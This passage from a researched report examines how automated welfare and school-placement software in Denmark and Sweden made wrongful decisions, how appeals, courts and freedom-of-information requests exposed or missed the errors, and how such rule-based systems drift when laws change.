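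Stopping then was a reasonable use of an ombudsman's limited resources if the main aim was to get people their money back. But the defective design was still in use, and nobody had yet counted the cuts made without a decision. KL sent its figures to STAR five days later. The ombudsman also left his most serious question unanswered, which was whether the municipalities had started using KY too early.

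### Workarounds, repayment and a new design

The first workaround came in May 2022, when KL suggested that job centres give exemptions a false end date far in the future, so that none would expire before a caseworker had considered it. In June STAR dropped the compulsory end date until the municipalities found a lasting solution, and in October KOMBIT added a workaround in KY itself.

These measures reduced the risk of wrongful cuts, but someone who recovered might now stay exempt because nobody looked at the case again. About 11 per cent of the exemptions that had already ended had lasted more than 12 months, while half of the current ones in the audit were open-ended or set to last longer than that. Lene would be much better off with this mistake than with the old one. The auditors found no errors connected with the new practice, but they stressed that it was very recent and wanted managers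 to monitor whether the number of exemptions rose.

To address the second fault, KOMBIT changed KY so that the caseworker received the task about 14 days before the cut, under a clearer title. KY still made the cut automatically, so staff had to finish the task in time. After STAR wrote to all municipalities in January 2023, Claus Ørum Mogensen of KL promised in a statement carried by DK Nyt that the municipalities would take special care until KOMBIT had fixed the system. The auditors warned that the new routine relied so heavily on manual work that further errors were a considerable risk, and recommended checking every decision for a period.

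Repayment also took a lot of manual work. In November 2021 the ministry complained in *Kommunerne skal undersøge for fejl i administrationen af 225-timersreglen på kontanthjælpsområdet* (2021) that most municipalities had not adequately answered STAR's requests for a review, or had not answered at all. According to Frederikssund Kommune's *Brev til Beskæftigelsesministeren* (2022), when the municipality asked what was missing from its answer, STAR acknowledged that it had not described its requirements well enough. Lists from KMD Aktiv had proved insufficient, so staff had to go through every case by hand.

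Not everyone got their money back. Copenhagen found 40 exempt people whose benefits had been cut and repaid 25 of them, but considered the other 15 claims time-barred. Among the 234 married people, just under 76 per cent had received full repayment by April 2023, and 55 cases were still unclear. Data protection rules barred KL and KOMBIT from receiving these people's identity numbers, so it was cumbersome to tell the 42 municipalities concerned which cases to check.

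By December 2023 the municipalities had checked all 55 and repaid those who had wrongly lost money. *En fortsat dialog om administrationen og understøttelsen af 225-timersreglen* (2023), a letter from Styrelsen for Arbejdsmarked og Rekruttering (STAR) to KL, also records KL's assurance that everyone whose benefit KY had cut without a decision had received the money. KL had no reason to think that the 78 municipalities outside the audit had done any better than the 20 in it. STAR considered the follow-up satisfactory based on what KL had told it.

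The redesign was due in early January 2024. KOMBIT's *Status på videreudvikling af Kommunernes Ydelsessystem* (2023) describes a new step in which a caseworker checks the date of the cut and sends the decision letter. A recalculation would reduce the benefit only after that decision. The change altered caseworkers' routines so much that KOMBIT planned three webinars and three question sessions for the municipalities, the last in April 2024. The rule itself ended on 1 July 2025, about 18 months after the redesign was due.

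## What a person needs in order to appeal

BDO's auditors examined 142 cuts under the 225-hour rule and found only two complaints to a caseworker, although at least 28 of the cuts were wrongful. A right of appeal is of little use to someone who does not know that the authority has made a decision, what the reasons were, or where to complain. For an appeal to work in practice, the complaint must also reach a human with the power to change the result. If the fault is in the software, that person must be able to examine the software.

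### Letters that may or may not be decisions

In March 2023 Borgerrådgiveren, Copenhagen's municipal ombudsman, opened an inquiry into KY's letters after noticing one that mentioned the recipient's *ydelsesart*, or "type of benefit", without naming the benefit. KY should have replaced this placeholder with the name of the benefit, such as "cash benefit". KOMBIT had drafted the letter for use nationwide.

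The city's employment administration reported that 169 of the 200 letters in KY were part of an automated process. In one account it said that no caseworker read these 169 before KY sent them, and in another that the process could be only partly automatic. It eventually listed six letters as decisions. KY made three of these decisions by itself. They ended the wage subsidy for people in flex jobs (jobs adapted to a reduced capacity for work) as they neared pension age, gave notice of a cut in the benefit for people without such a job, and applied a cap on cash benefits. Caseworkers made the other three, which concerned the 225-hour rule, and KY sent the letters in batches.

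The letter that prompted the inquiry was one of the six, yet the administration also maintained that it was not a decision. The letter told recipients that a newly registered absence did not change the cut in their benefit. The administration regarded the assessment behind the letter as a procedural step and concluded that KOMBIT should remove the appeal guidance. But a recipient who thinks an illness should have stopped the cut would want to contest that assessment.

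The administration also changed its mind about the payment statement, a document like a payslip that every recipient gets each month. In September 2023 it called the statement a fully automatic decision. In October 2024 it said this was true only of the flex-job subsidy, where a caseworker calculates the amount and the statement itself is the decision. Ankestyrelsen had accepted this arrangement. For cash benefits, the statement follows from an earlier decision, and a caseworker has to make a new decision whenever the amount changes, even for a single month. When KY cut benefits without a decision, a lower figure on the statement was probably the only notice people got.

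People on the flex-job subsidy have good reason to read their statements closely, because Ankestyrelsen reported in 2020 that it changed or sent back more than half of the subsidy cases it reviewed. Anyone who mistakes the statement for a payslip and files it away can easily miss the four-week deadline for appealing.

Borgerrådgiveren closed the inquiry in April 2025. He found it regrettable that the administration had worked out which letters were decisions only because he had asked. He had not investigated whether the administration told people when a decision was automated, as data protection law requires. But its shifting answers made him doubt that it did, and he recommended that it check.

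### The defence of the automatic decisions

The administration argued that the three fully automatic decisions rested on objective statutory criteria, such as age, each with a fixed legal effect. KY used no sensitive data for them and collected nothing new from the person or anyone else. The administration saw no need for a further hearing because people already knew the facts from earlier decisions or had supplied them themselves. The letters explained how to appeal, so anyone who disagreed could have a human consider the case.

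This is convincing for age, because people know their own birthday and the authority seldom records it wrongly. It is less convincing for other entries in a benefits system. An exemption's end date is as definite as a birthday, but under the 225-hour rule job centres often entered one without deciding anything. When a criterion is objective but the data are wrong, a hearing letter is the last chance to find the error before payments stop.

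The appeal guidance is a real safeguard, and the Danish Ministry of Justice's report on the GDPR generally treats an appeal to a human as a suitable safeguard. But it helps only after the decision has been made, and only people who use it. According to Ankestyrelsen, appeals against municipal decisions on social and employment matters took 26.3 weeks on average in 2024, almost nine weeks longer than the year before, which is a long wait for money meant for food and rent.

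### Reasons and appeal guidance

Municipalities often fail to explain their decisions properly, whether or not they use software. Ankestyrelsen (2025) recorded at least one procedural error in 24 per cent of the roughly 17,300 municipal cases it reviewed in 2024.

| What the municipality got wrong | Criticisms in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Gave inadequate reasons | 1,757 |
| Did not investigate enough | 1,636 |
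| Reassessed its decision inadequately after the complaint | 334 |
| Did not hear the person | 185 |
| Gave inadequate appeal guidance | 84 |
| Did not notify the person of the decision | 30 |

The last two figures are probably low in part because these errors prevent appeals. Someone who never hears of a decision seldom appeals it, so few such cases reach the board and get counted. Poor reasons in a decision letter don't have the same effect, since a person can appeal because the letter makes no sense.

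If the reasons for a refusal are incomplete but the board agrees with the outcome, it upholds the decision and criticises the municipality. If there are no reasons, the board cannot tell why the municipality refused, so it sends the case back.

Standard letters can also contain reasons that are too vague to use. To remove the stray placeholder in Copenhagen, KOMBIT planned to write "support" and "your support" in every letter. Borgerrådgiveren warned that people who receive several benefits might not know which one the letter was about, and that the letter would then not meet the legal requirement to give reasons. He recommended naming the benefit.

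### An appeal that the municipality mishandled

An appeal also depends on the people who receive it. In *Socialnämnden i Lindesbergs kommun kritiseras för hanteringen i samband med ett överklagande* (2026), the Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO) Thomas Norling criticised the social welfare board of Lindesberg, a municipality in central Sweden, for how it handled an appeal. The woman who complained to him said the board had refused her social assistance because she could not prove that she did not have BankID, the electronic ID that most Swedes use for banking and public services. It is hard to think of a document that would prove this. Norling did not rule on the refusal itself.

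The woman appealed and enclosed a paper with a telephone number the board had not seen before. A caseworker looked the number up in Swish, a payment app that works with BankID, and found that it was hers and connected to the app. The caseworker then called her, told her about the check and asked twice whether she wanted to continue her appeal. The board defended the call as a chance for her to respond before it wrote to the court.

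Norling rejected this. Once the board had made its decision, all it had left to do was confirm that the appeal was in time, correct any obvious error and forward the appeal to the court. Instead it had investigated further, apparently to find more support for the refusal. The check had no legal basis, and the caseworker seemed to have used a private phone. The question about going on with the appeal was probably not an attempt to make her withdraw it, but she could obviously have taken it that way. The board also took 12 days to forward the appeal, which Norling considered too slow.

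The appeal instructions also contained mistakes. The board told people to sign their appeals, although the law does not require a signature. It said it would forward an appeal if it did not change the decision, but it has to forward every appeal that arrives in time. The board still believed it had acted correctly after Norling asked it to explain itself, and this seems to have troubled him most.

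JO mentions no software that decided the case or proposed an outcome. As far as its decision shows, people refused the application, made the check and placed the call, and the only program involved was the app on the caseworker's phone. Lindesberg is therefore not an example of automation going wrong, but it gives reason to doubt that an automated decision is safe just because a human will handle the complaint.

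The dispute over BankID is still relevant to automation because Trelleborg's program took in only applications made online with an electronic ID. Someone without an electronic ID needs another way to apply, and needs the municipality to believe that they don't have one.

### A court that never saw the algorithm

Charlotta Kronblad, a parent, researcher and former lawyer, asked a court to examine the software that allocated school places in Gothenburg. She describes the case in her chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from the European think tank FEPS. Her account gives the claimant's side, though the city's auditors later confirmed much of it.

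On 30 April 2020 Gothenburg published the first school placements it had made with an algorithm. The class of Kronblad's son was split among eight schools. About a hundred children from one central district were assigned to schools across the river, a journey by tram, bus and boat. By law, children should go to the school their parents choose unless this would deprive another child of a place nearby. If the city ranks children by distance, it must use the walking or cycling route, but the software used the straight-line distance.

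Suppose Elsa and Adam both want the last place in year 7 at the same school. Elsa lives 1.2 kilometres away in a straight line and 1.5 on foot. Adam lives across the river, 900 metres away in a straight line and five kilometres on foot. The software uses straight-line distance, so it gives Adam the place and sends Elsa to a school five kilometres from her home, where she may displace another child. If her parents ask why, the city can answer that another child lived closer, which is true by its own measure. They can't discover the mistake unless they know Adam's address or how the software measures distance.

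The city's own correction would not have helped Elsa. Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020) explains that staff looked for pupils whose school was too far away, including those who had not appealed, and offered them a closer one. This was fairer than helping only those who complained. But the limit for years 7 to 9 was about eight kilometres, and Elsa's school was within it. The city also let pupils keep their places if they wanted to.

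In May 2020 Kronblad applied for a legality review to have all the placements annulled. She argued that software had made the decisions, which municipalities could not yet lawfully allow, and that the code broke the rules on preferences and distance. In an article for FEPS (2025), she says she asked the city for the algorithm in about 20 emails. The city neither sent her the code nor formally refused, so she had no refusal to appeal. She worked backwards from the actual placements to show how the program must have ranked the children.

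The city replied that the system was only decision support, and offered no evidence. In its judgment in case 6541-20, as Kronblad quotes it, the administrative court held that where the parties disagreed on the facts, she had to "disprove the claims of the authority" and prove that software had made the decisions. The court found her analysis insufficient and ruled against her without asking to see the algorithm.

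The court had some reason to place the burden of proof on Kronblad, since residents can challenge many municipal decisions and a court can't make the municipality prove each time that it acted lawfully. But the city could have answered the question by handing over its program, while Kronblad could only infer how it worked. She points out that Swedish courts sometimes shift the burden of proof when only one party has access to the evidence, and that the court could itself have requested the material.

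The administrative court of appeal refused to take her case. While she was seeking leave to appeal from the Supreme Administrative Court, the city's auditors published their report, which she submitted as new evidence. They had found that the school authority ignored warnings from headteachers and the software's developers, and made only a few spot checks before publishing its decisions. The official who formally made the decisions had not seen them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the software only supported decision-making. Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionen granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021) records that the auditors gave the school board the more severe of their two grades of criticism. The Supreme Administrative Court still refused leave to appeal, without giving reasons. According to Kronblad, about 700 children spent all of lower secondary school in the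 wrong place.

The authority had avoided a full check because it feared that staff would be tempted to alter individual placements. This fear had some basis. An outside review, summarised in Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020), found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on caseworkers. None of the placements in its sample was wrong for that reason, but the lack of a proper case system created a risk that staff had changed decisions without good grounds. Because the most insistent parents may otherwise get the best schools, anyone who can overrule the software needs to record each change and the reason for it.

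Kronblad proposes that authorities should have to prove that their software is lawful, and that courts should be able to review the code as well as individual decisions. Her case supports both proposals. The error was simple enough to explain in one sentence, and once the city's auditors had looked, people could understand it without expert knowledge.

### The EU Court on explanations

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice strengthened the right to know how an automated decision was made. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her credit standing as too low. The agency later gave her information suggesting that her standing was very good. An Austrian court held in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the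 ruling, declined to do so.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, whoever is responsible for an automated decision must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data they used and how. In the judgment, the Court held that the main purpose of this explanation is to let her give her view and contest the decision. A complex formula does not meet the requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

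An explanation of this kind would suit Trelleborg's program well. Suppose it refused the single mother's renewal and the letter read, "We found no current activity plan. With one, you would have received 7,170 kronor." She could reply that she had agreed on a plan in March, and a caseworker could see that nobody had entered it. To appeal, Elsa's parents would have needed to know only that the distance was measured in a straight line.

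The Court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law did. This matters for software that a municipality has bought, although in Gothenburg the difficulty was that the court had not asked for the program.

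The ruling is of limited use in social assistance because it concerns decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. If the Danish Ministry of Justice is right that pure calculations fall outside that article, people who receive KY's automatic decisions have to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons. An authority can also deny that a decision was automated, as Gothenburg did, and the person may then have to prove that software made the decision before they can get the information that would show this.

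An explanation of one decision does not necessarily reveal a fault that affects many. The Austrian court's expert had wanted the agency to release a list of scores from the six months before and after the woman's, so that the woman could check whether it had treated her consistently. The Court left it to the authority or court to decide whether to grant access to such data. In Gothenburg, families first suspected a systematic error over the holiday weekend, when they compared their children's placements. People on social assistance are less likely to compare their payments with their neighbours'.

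### How slowly appeals reveal a fault

Even when people can appeal, few appeals may reach anyone who could recognise a fault in the software. Suppose a municipality receives 1,000 applications a month and its software decides a third of them. If 2% of those decisions are wrong and 5% of the people affected appeal, the wrong decisions will lead to about four appeals a year.

| | A month | A year |
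|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Automated decisions | 333 | 4,000 |
| Wrong automated decisions | 6.7 | 80 |
| Appeals against them | 0.33 | 4 |

On average, one appeal arrives every three months. In that time the software makes 20 wrong decisions, and if people decide independently whether to appeal, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that nobody has appealed. If an appeal comes after three months and takes Ankestyrelsen's average of 26 weeks, the ruling arrives nine months after the fault began, when the software has made about 60 wrong decisions. A reviewer who wants to see three similar cases before suspecting the software will typically wait 15 months, and by then it has made 100 wrong decisions. At Trelleborg's volume of about 100 automated decisions a month, the same percentages give one appeal every ten months.

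The four appeals a year are also easy to overlook. If people appealed one per cent of all the other decisions, they would file about 119 other appeals a year.

Some faults would take even longer to emerge, because a wrong rule tends to affect the same households every month. The 80 wrong decisions might concern only seven households, and people who accept the first decision will often accept the next. If each household decides only once whether to appeal, there is about a 70 per cent chance that none ever will. If the program pays people too much, they have no reason to appeal.

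The five per cent is an assumption, and the real share depends on how easily people can recognise a mistake. If both complaints in the Danish audit came from the 28 people with wrongful cuts, seven per cent of them complained. In Gothenburg, about 875 families appealed, and preliminary figures imply that about 1,400 children got none of the schools they had chosen. If all the appeals came from that group, about six in ten of them appealed. Parents know which school they chose and how far away the new one is, whereas an error in a benefit calculated from several agencies' data is much harder to see.

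A shared system offers a better chance of noticing a pattern. If all 98 Danish municipalities had the volumes in the table and used the same faulty program, there would be about 33 appeals a month, and all of them would go to Ankestyrelsen unless the municipalities corrected the decisions first. Someone there would still have to recognize that the appeals were related. The board's statistics on reversals do not separate automated decisions from others, so they can't show whether people appeal automated decisions more or less often, or how often they win.

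Ankestyrelsen (2025) reports that it reversed 31 per cent of the 17,307 municipal decisions it reviewed in 2024. For decisions under the act that covers cash benefits, its figures imply about 1,140 reversals in 5,117 cases, or 22 per cent. Most reversals of municipal decisions send the case back to the municipality, which may reach the same result again.

These percentages cover only the decisions that people appealed. They do not show how many of all municipal decisions are wrong or how many people appeal, as the Danish social affairs and housing ministry, Social- og Boligministeriet, points out. To learn how many decisions are wrong, someone has to examine cases that nobody appealed. A parliamentary question published by Folketinget cites such a review, of support for parents who train their disabled children at home. Ankestyrelsen reversed 60 per cent of the decisions that parents appealed,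 but just over a third of the unappealed cases in the review also had significant legal flaws. The same method would work for KY's automatic decisions if the municipalities can identify them.

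## What disclosure of Trelleborg's code revealed

Outsiders can also look for faults by asking an authority how its program makes decisions. In Trelleborg, a trade union economist asked for an explanation but never got one he considered adequate. A journalist went to court and won access to the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Other journalists then analysed the code and learned little about how the town decided on social assistance, but they found the names and identity numbers of about 250 people in the files.

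Both requests relied at least partly on Sweden's principle of public access, which dates from 1766. FEPS explains in its book that anyone may normally see a document that an authority holds and has either received or drawn up, and that the authority must hand it over without delay.

### The union's request for an explanation

In June 2018 Simon Vinge, chief economist at Akademikerförbundet SSR, asked Trelleborg how its program worked and reached decisions. The municipality spoke and met with him several times and showed him a short film about the automation. He then asked for pictures of the screens caseworkers used to handle applications. After waiting almost a year for a reply, he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO) in September 2019 that the municipality had delayed its answer and could not give him meaningful information.

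After the complaint, he received some screenshots and a flow chart. He told AlgorithmWatch that he still didn't know "which parameters lead to a declined application". Trelleborg said it had supplied everything he had asked for.

That may be true of the screenshots, but he originally asked how the program decides. A flow chart might contain a box labelled "current activity plan?", with one arrow to approval and another to refusal. This shows that the plan matters, but not whether a plan still counts as current if its follow-up date passed yesterday.

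The town probably had more useful material in the refusal templates that staff wrote a month after Vinge's first request. These would have shown him the main grounds for refusing an application, though perhaps not the exact conditions the program tested.

Vinge's legal position had two weaknesses. The union relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. That right belongs to the person whose data the authority uses, so a refused applicant could invoke it more easily than a union economist. Anyone can use the principle of public access, but it covers only existing documents. If nobody in Trelleborg had written a plain explanation, Vinge had no document to demand. In a law thesis, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande inom den offentliga förvaltningen*, Myrenius (2020) compared both routes with a party's right to see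 the material in their own case and concluded that Swedish law did not guarantee insight into an authority's algorithms in every case.

In spring 2020 AlgorithmWatch expected JO to decide the case within months, but the union had still heard nothing that autumn. It is unclear how the case ended. Even criticism from JO would not have forced the town to write an explanation.

### The journalist's request for the code

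Freddi Ramel, a journalist at Swedish public radio, asked for the source code in the autumn of 2019. The Danish company that had written it referred him back to Trelleborg. The municipality replied that the code was not an official document, and when Ramel appealed, it argued that the code was a trade secret. The appeal went to the administrative court of appeal in Gothenburg, according to *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system*, a 2020 presentation by Anne Kaun, a media researcher who studied both disputes.

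The court ruled for Ramel on 21 February 2020. It reasoned that the company had developed the software for Trelleborg's specific needs and that the municipality now owned it, rather than licensing it from a company that still controlled it for commercial purposes. The court also found that releasing the code would not harm any individual.

*Myndigheters datorprogram*, by the law student André Svensson (2017), had already described how the principle of public access covers authorities' computer programs, in conflict with the copyright holder's interests. The judgment's reasoning about ownership may therefore matter more than its conclusion that code can be an official document. If a municipality licenses a standard product instead of commissioning its own, the seller has a better argument for secrecy, so the purchasing contract may determine whether residents can read the rules, years before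 anyone asks to see them.

In a later case, a man asked the administrative court of appeal in Sundsvall to compile source code from a court file and show him the result on a screen. The court refused because it had no compiler, the software that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It suggested he might be able to see printouts instead, but he didn't want them. In *HFD 2024 Not 35* (2024), Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) held that the law on public access did not require the lower court to do what he asked.

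Trelleborg, by contrast, already ran its program every morning. But a resident who asked the town to test the program on an invented application would be requesting a result that did not yet exist, and the principle of public access probably does not cover such requests.

### What the files contained

After the ruling became public, journalists at the weekly *Dagens Samhälle* also requested the code. J++, a group of data journalists, investigated Trelleborg's program for the weekly and for AlgorithmWatch (J++, *Algorithm investigations*, 2020).

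The code consisted of 136,000 lines in 127 XML files. XML is a text format that labels each piece of information, so a person can read the files. At ten seconds a line, reading them all would take about 380 hours, or more than nine working weeks.

Most of these lines probably have little to do with social assistance law. The program operates other programs, so its instructions have to specify which window to open, which field to copy and what to do if a page fails to load. A reader has to search among these instructions for the conditions that stop an application or lead to a refusal.

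AlgorithmWatch reports that some of Trelleborg's files seemed to contain older sets of rules that were no longer in use, and that the code interacted with other software. Without the data that the program used, nobody could be certain what the rules meant. In a hypothetical case, one file might contain an instruction to stop if field 14 has risen by more than 500 since last month, while another contains the same instruction with a limit of 1,000. The reader would have to discover that field 14 holds the rent, which comes from a different program, and work out which of the two files the town still uses.

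It took a lot of effort to begin outlining a general decision tree from the code. The published analysis does not specify how much a recipient's rent must rise before the program stops, which is one of the first things an applicant might want to know. Vinge wrote to AlgorithmWatch that having the code changed nothing.

### Names and identity numbers in the code

The roughly 250 people named in the files seemed to have had earlier contact with the municipality about welfare. Kaun, in *Sueing the Algorithm*, adds that the files also contained information about home care for elderly people. The data had apparently been in the files since 2017. When *Dagens Samhälle* asked for the code, Trelleborg forwarded the request to the Danish company, and nobody checked the material the company supplied for sensitive information before the journalists received it.

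A program that renews social assistance has no obvious need for details of home care. A plausible explanation for their presence is that the programmers used real cases during development and their tools saved some of what appeared on the screen. Subcontractors who worked on the code could then have seen the data long before journalists did.

The municipality began investigating how the data had ended up in the code and why nobody had screened the files before releasing them. According to a *Dagens Samhälle* headline in J++'s list of articles, Trelleborg was reporting the leak. The report presumably went to the data protection authority, which EU law requires organisations to notify of most such breaches. It is unclear what the authority did about it.

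If the data had been in the code since 2017, it was there when the court found that releasing the code would harm no individual. The judges probably meant the software company, because the parties were arguing about a trade secret and the Swedish legal term for an individual (*enskild*) can include a business. Neither the court nor the town seems to have known that the files named recipients of welfare services.

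This is a reason to check code before releasing it, but a weak reason to keep it secret. A municipality can black out names and identity numbers, as it would in a paper file. It should also keep them out of the code, because the programmers could see the 250 people's details whether or not a journalist requested the code.

### How each side defined the program

Kaun sees the two disputes as part of a negotiation over what automated decision-making is. She uses the researcher Robert Willim's term "mundanization" for the way people develop everyday understandings of complicated technology. Early in the project, for example, Trelleborg's staff drew the program together on a flip chart, each adding a part, and named it Ernst. Nacka, a municipality near Stockholm that modelled its automation on Trelleborg's, had a robot called Yasmine, according to AlgorithmWatch.

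By October 2018 Trelleborg had dropped the name and preferred the term "automated handling". The project leader argued that the town did not really make fully automated decisions, because a civil servant answered the main question, which was whether the applicant was available for work. The union regarded the system as a process that residents should be able to understand, while Ramel was interested in the code behind it.

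Kaun's approach helps explain why Ramel succeeded where Vinge did not. Source code is a definite thing, so a court could order the town to hand it over. "Meaningful information" has no fixed form, so the union had to describe it as something more concrete, a decision tree and pictures of the screens, which the town could supply without explaining much. But analyzing competing definitions does not establish which one is best, and the project leader's definition has a serious weakness. Availability for work does not determine how much money someone gets, and the program calculated that amount without a civil servant.

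How agencies define automated decision-making also affects how much anyone knows about its use elsewhere. Kaun asked all 321 Swedish public agencies where they used automated decision-making that directly affected people. Of the 213 that replied, only 15 said they used it in some form. She had told them that robotic process automation counted, but an agency that thought of its program as a tool for its staff might still have answered no. The true number could also be higher because a third of the agencies did not reply in time or could not be reached.

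### Code, rules, reasons and statistics

Someone who asks how a program decides may want the code, the rule in plain words, the reasons for one decision, or statistics on many decisions. These reveal different faults, as an invented example shows. In March, a new caseworker in Trelleborg starts entering activity plan dates in a format that the program can't read. The program treats the plans as missing and refuses her clients' renewals, including that of the single mother with an eight-year-old child.

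The code compares each plan's date with today's date, which looks correct. The plain-language rule, that recipients need a current activity plan, is also correct. But the letter to the mother gives the lack of a current plan as the reason for the decision, and she remembers agreeing to one on 3 March, so she can contest the decision without ever seeing the code.

Statistics would show that other recipients had the same problem. Suppose the program refused four renewals in February for lack of a plan and 20 in March, and that 16 of the 20 recipients had the same caseworker. An auditor who saw these figures would know to check that caseworker's cases, and could then use the code to find out why the program had rejected the dates.

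| What someone might want | Who can use it best | What the disputes produced |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Auditors, and journalists with technical help | Ramel obtained it |
| Rule in plain words | Applicants and journalists | Vinge obtained a flow chart and screenshots, but no full explanation |
| Reasons in one case | The applicant | Nothing |
| Statistics on outcomes | Auditors and journalists | Nothing |

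The reasons for a decision matter most to someone whose application has been rejected. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen have explained that good reasons can convince a person that the decision is right or give them grounds to ask the authority to reconsider. For someone who has not yet applied, a plain-language statement of the rule is more useful. If the mother knows that the program looks for a current plan, she can ask her caseworker to check the plan's date.

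Trelleborg published the share of cases in which its software made the decision, but those figures do not show whom the software refused or why. Stockholm University set out to study approval rates and variation in decisions, among other things, in towns where software proposes decisions. The same figures for Trelleborg would let a journalist compare the program with the caseworkers. But with only about 100 automated decisions a month, a rise from four refusals to seven could easily be chance, and very detailed tables might reveal who the recipients were.

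### Whether access to the code matters

Akademikerförbundet SSR came to regard access to program code as inadequate. Its guide for local representatives, *Din kollega har blivit en algoritm* (2023), argues that people's rights must never depend on their being able to program. The union wants the state to work out how authorities should disclose algorithms, so that each municipality does not have to weigh openness against privacy, security and trade secrets by itself.

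The union has its own interest in transparency because it wants to influence how employers automate its members' work, but the argument holds for applicants too. In the introduction to FEPS's book, Vinge and his co-editor Maja Fjaestad support teaching people more about technology but insist that technical knowledge must not replace explanation.

This is a good case for requiring plain explanations, but the code is still useful. A municipality can describe its own program wrongly, on purpose or by mistake, and the code lets others check the description. The parent in the Gothenburg school case had no such way to check. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* reports that in 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for an electricity subsidy, though Civio had already found errors in 2019 without the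 code. In saying that the code changed nothing, Vinge also overlooks the personal data, which a flow chart would not have revealed.

Applicants could exploit exact rules if they were published. If people know that the program stops when housing costs rise by more than 500 kronor, some may claim an extra 490. But the town already checked every tenth new application, and random checks of renewals would work even if everyone knew the limit. Secrecy is easier to defend for software that selects people for fraud investigations, such as the Social Insurance Agency's model, than for rules on who is entitled to money.

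A municipality could make its explanation easier to check by publishing a few invented applications with the program's results. One might show that the program renews the benefit when the rent rises by 400 kronor, and another that it passes the case to a caseworker when the rent rises by 600. Applicants could understand these examples, and a journalist with a programmer's help could compare them with the code. The municipality would have to date the examples and run them again whenever the program changed. The older rules among Trelleborg's files suggest that the program had already changed by 2020, so even an accurate answer to Vinge in 2018 might have been out of date by the time Ramel won his case.

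## How fixed-rule systems drift

Trelleborg's program changes only when someone rewrites it. It can still drift, meaning that a gap grows between what it does and what the law, the facts or its purpose require. The law can change, and so can the connected registers, the way staff fill in the fields, and the municipality's aims. If the government raises the norm for an eight-year-old and nobody edits the figure of 3,820 kronor, the program will keep paying the old amount without an error message.

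### A new law and an old program

Sweden's new activity requirement is a hard test for software of this kind. Once someone has received support for three months in a row, the social welfare board must require them to take part in activities such as language training, help with job applications or a work placement. If they stay away without an acceptable reason, the board must refuse or reduce further support, unless there are special reasons not to. The amendment appeared in Svensk författningssamling on 2 June 2026 and took effect on 1 July, but the board's duty to impose the requirement first applied to support for October.

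Municipalities had seen earlier drafts, but programming from a draft would have been risky. Uppsala kommun noted that the first proposal exempted people for illness only if they received long-term sickness compensation. The March 2026 bill extended the exemption to people on several other benefits, including ordinary sickness benefit. A program written from the first version would have required people on sick leave to take part in activities.

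Suppose the single mother with an eight-year-old applies for October. The limit is 40 hours of activities a week, and the board must reduce this to leave time for job applications and other duties. If her plan sets aside eight hours for job applications, 32 remain. She gets a further ten hours off if her child is under eight or has not finished the first school year. Since her child is eight, she must do 32 hours if the child has finished that year and 22 if not. The application form did not previously need to include this question. The board must also adapt the hours to the childcare available.

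If Trelleborg still used its program as staff described it, the town would have to change at least five parts of the process.

| Part | What it did before | What it needs now |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Asked about income and expenses | Questions about the child's school year and childcare, and a way to send in a medical certificate |
| Data source | Supplied income data and the activity plan | Attendance records, months on support, and whether sickness benefit is full-time or part-time |
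| Rule | Required a current activity plan | A check that she is exempt or has taken part |
| Hand-off | Stopped for a significant change | A stop for any absence, so that a caseworker can judge the reason |
| Letter | Gave a missing plan as a ground for refusal | The activity she missed, and why her reason was not acceptable |

The medical certificate is new too. According to Socialstyrelsen's *Läkarintyg vid försörjningsstöd från 1 juli 2026* (2026), recipients must provide one if illness prevents them from being available for work or attending an activity. Even with a certificate, social services must assess how much each person can manage and which activity would suit them (SKR, 2026).

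Updating only part of the program can be worse than leaving it unchanged. If the town changed nothing, the program would renew the mother's benefit as long as she had a plan, even if she never attended. If the town updated only the data source and the rule, two days at home with a sick child could lead to an automatic refusal, and the letter would still give a missing plan as the reason. She would send in a copy of her plan, which would not address the actual reason for the refusal. The program would also have no basis for setting a smaller reduction, because the amendment does not specify an amount.

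Kungsbacka, where 12 social workers left in protest in 2018, had at least dealt with the question of who may decide. Kungjort's *Nya befogenheter för beslut om försörjningsstöd* (2026), on a website that summarises municipal decisions, reports that a Kungsbacka board approved a new list of delegated powers in late August. The list covers decisions to ask people to take part in activities, and to refuse or reduce assistance if they do not. No Swedish municipality appears to have published how it changed its software for this activity requirement, so we know what had to change but not whether any program fell behind.

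The consent requirement for sublet homes is a further change that takes effect in January 2027, according to Svensk författningssamling. It has an exception for special reasons. The requirement adds a question to the form and another case in which the program stops.

A later amendment in Svensk författningssamling moves the limit for the ten-hour reduction to the end of the second school year from July 2028. This is probably because Sweden plans to turn its preschool class into the first year of compulsory school, so today's first-years will be called second-years. For most families nothing will change. But a program that still used the end of the first year would add ten hours to a parent's week as soon as the child turned eight, up to five months too early.

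### How KY handled the Danish reform

Programmers had more time to prepare for Denmark's cash benefit reform. Folketinget passed it on 17 December 2024, and most of it applied from 1 July 2025. STAR's *Orientering til kommunerne og Ankestyrelsen om vedtagelse af L 13* (2024), sent the day after the vote, explains that everyone who had lost money under the 225-hour rule would have their full benefit restored from 1 July.

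To get more than the minimum rate, a person must generally have lived in Denmark for nine of the past ten years, and some must also have worked there full-time for two and a half of them. The software has to keep checking the residence condition, which must hold continuously, and store the result of the work check, which a person needs to pass only once.

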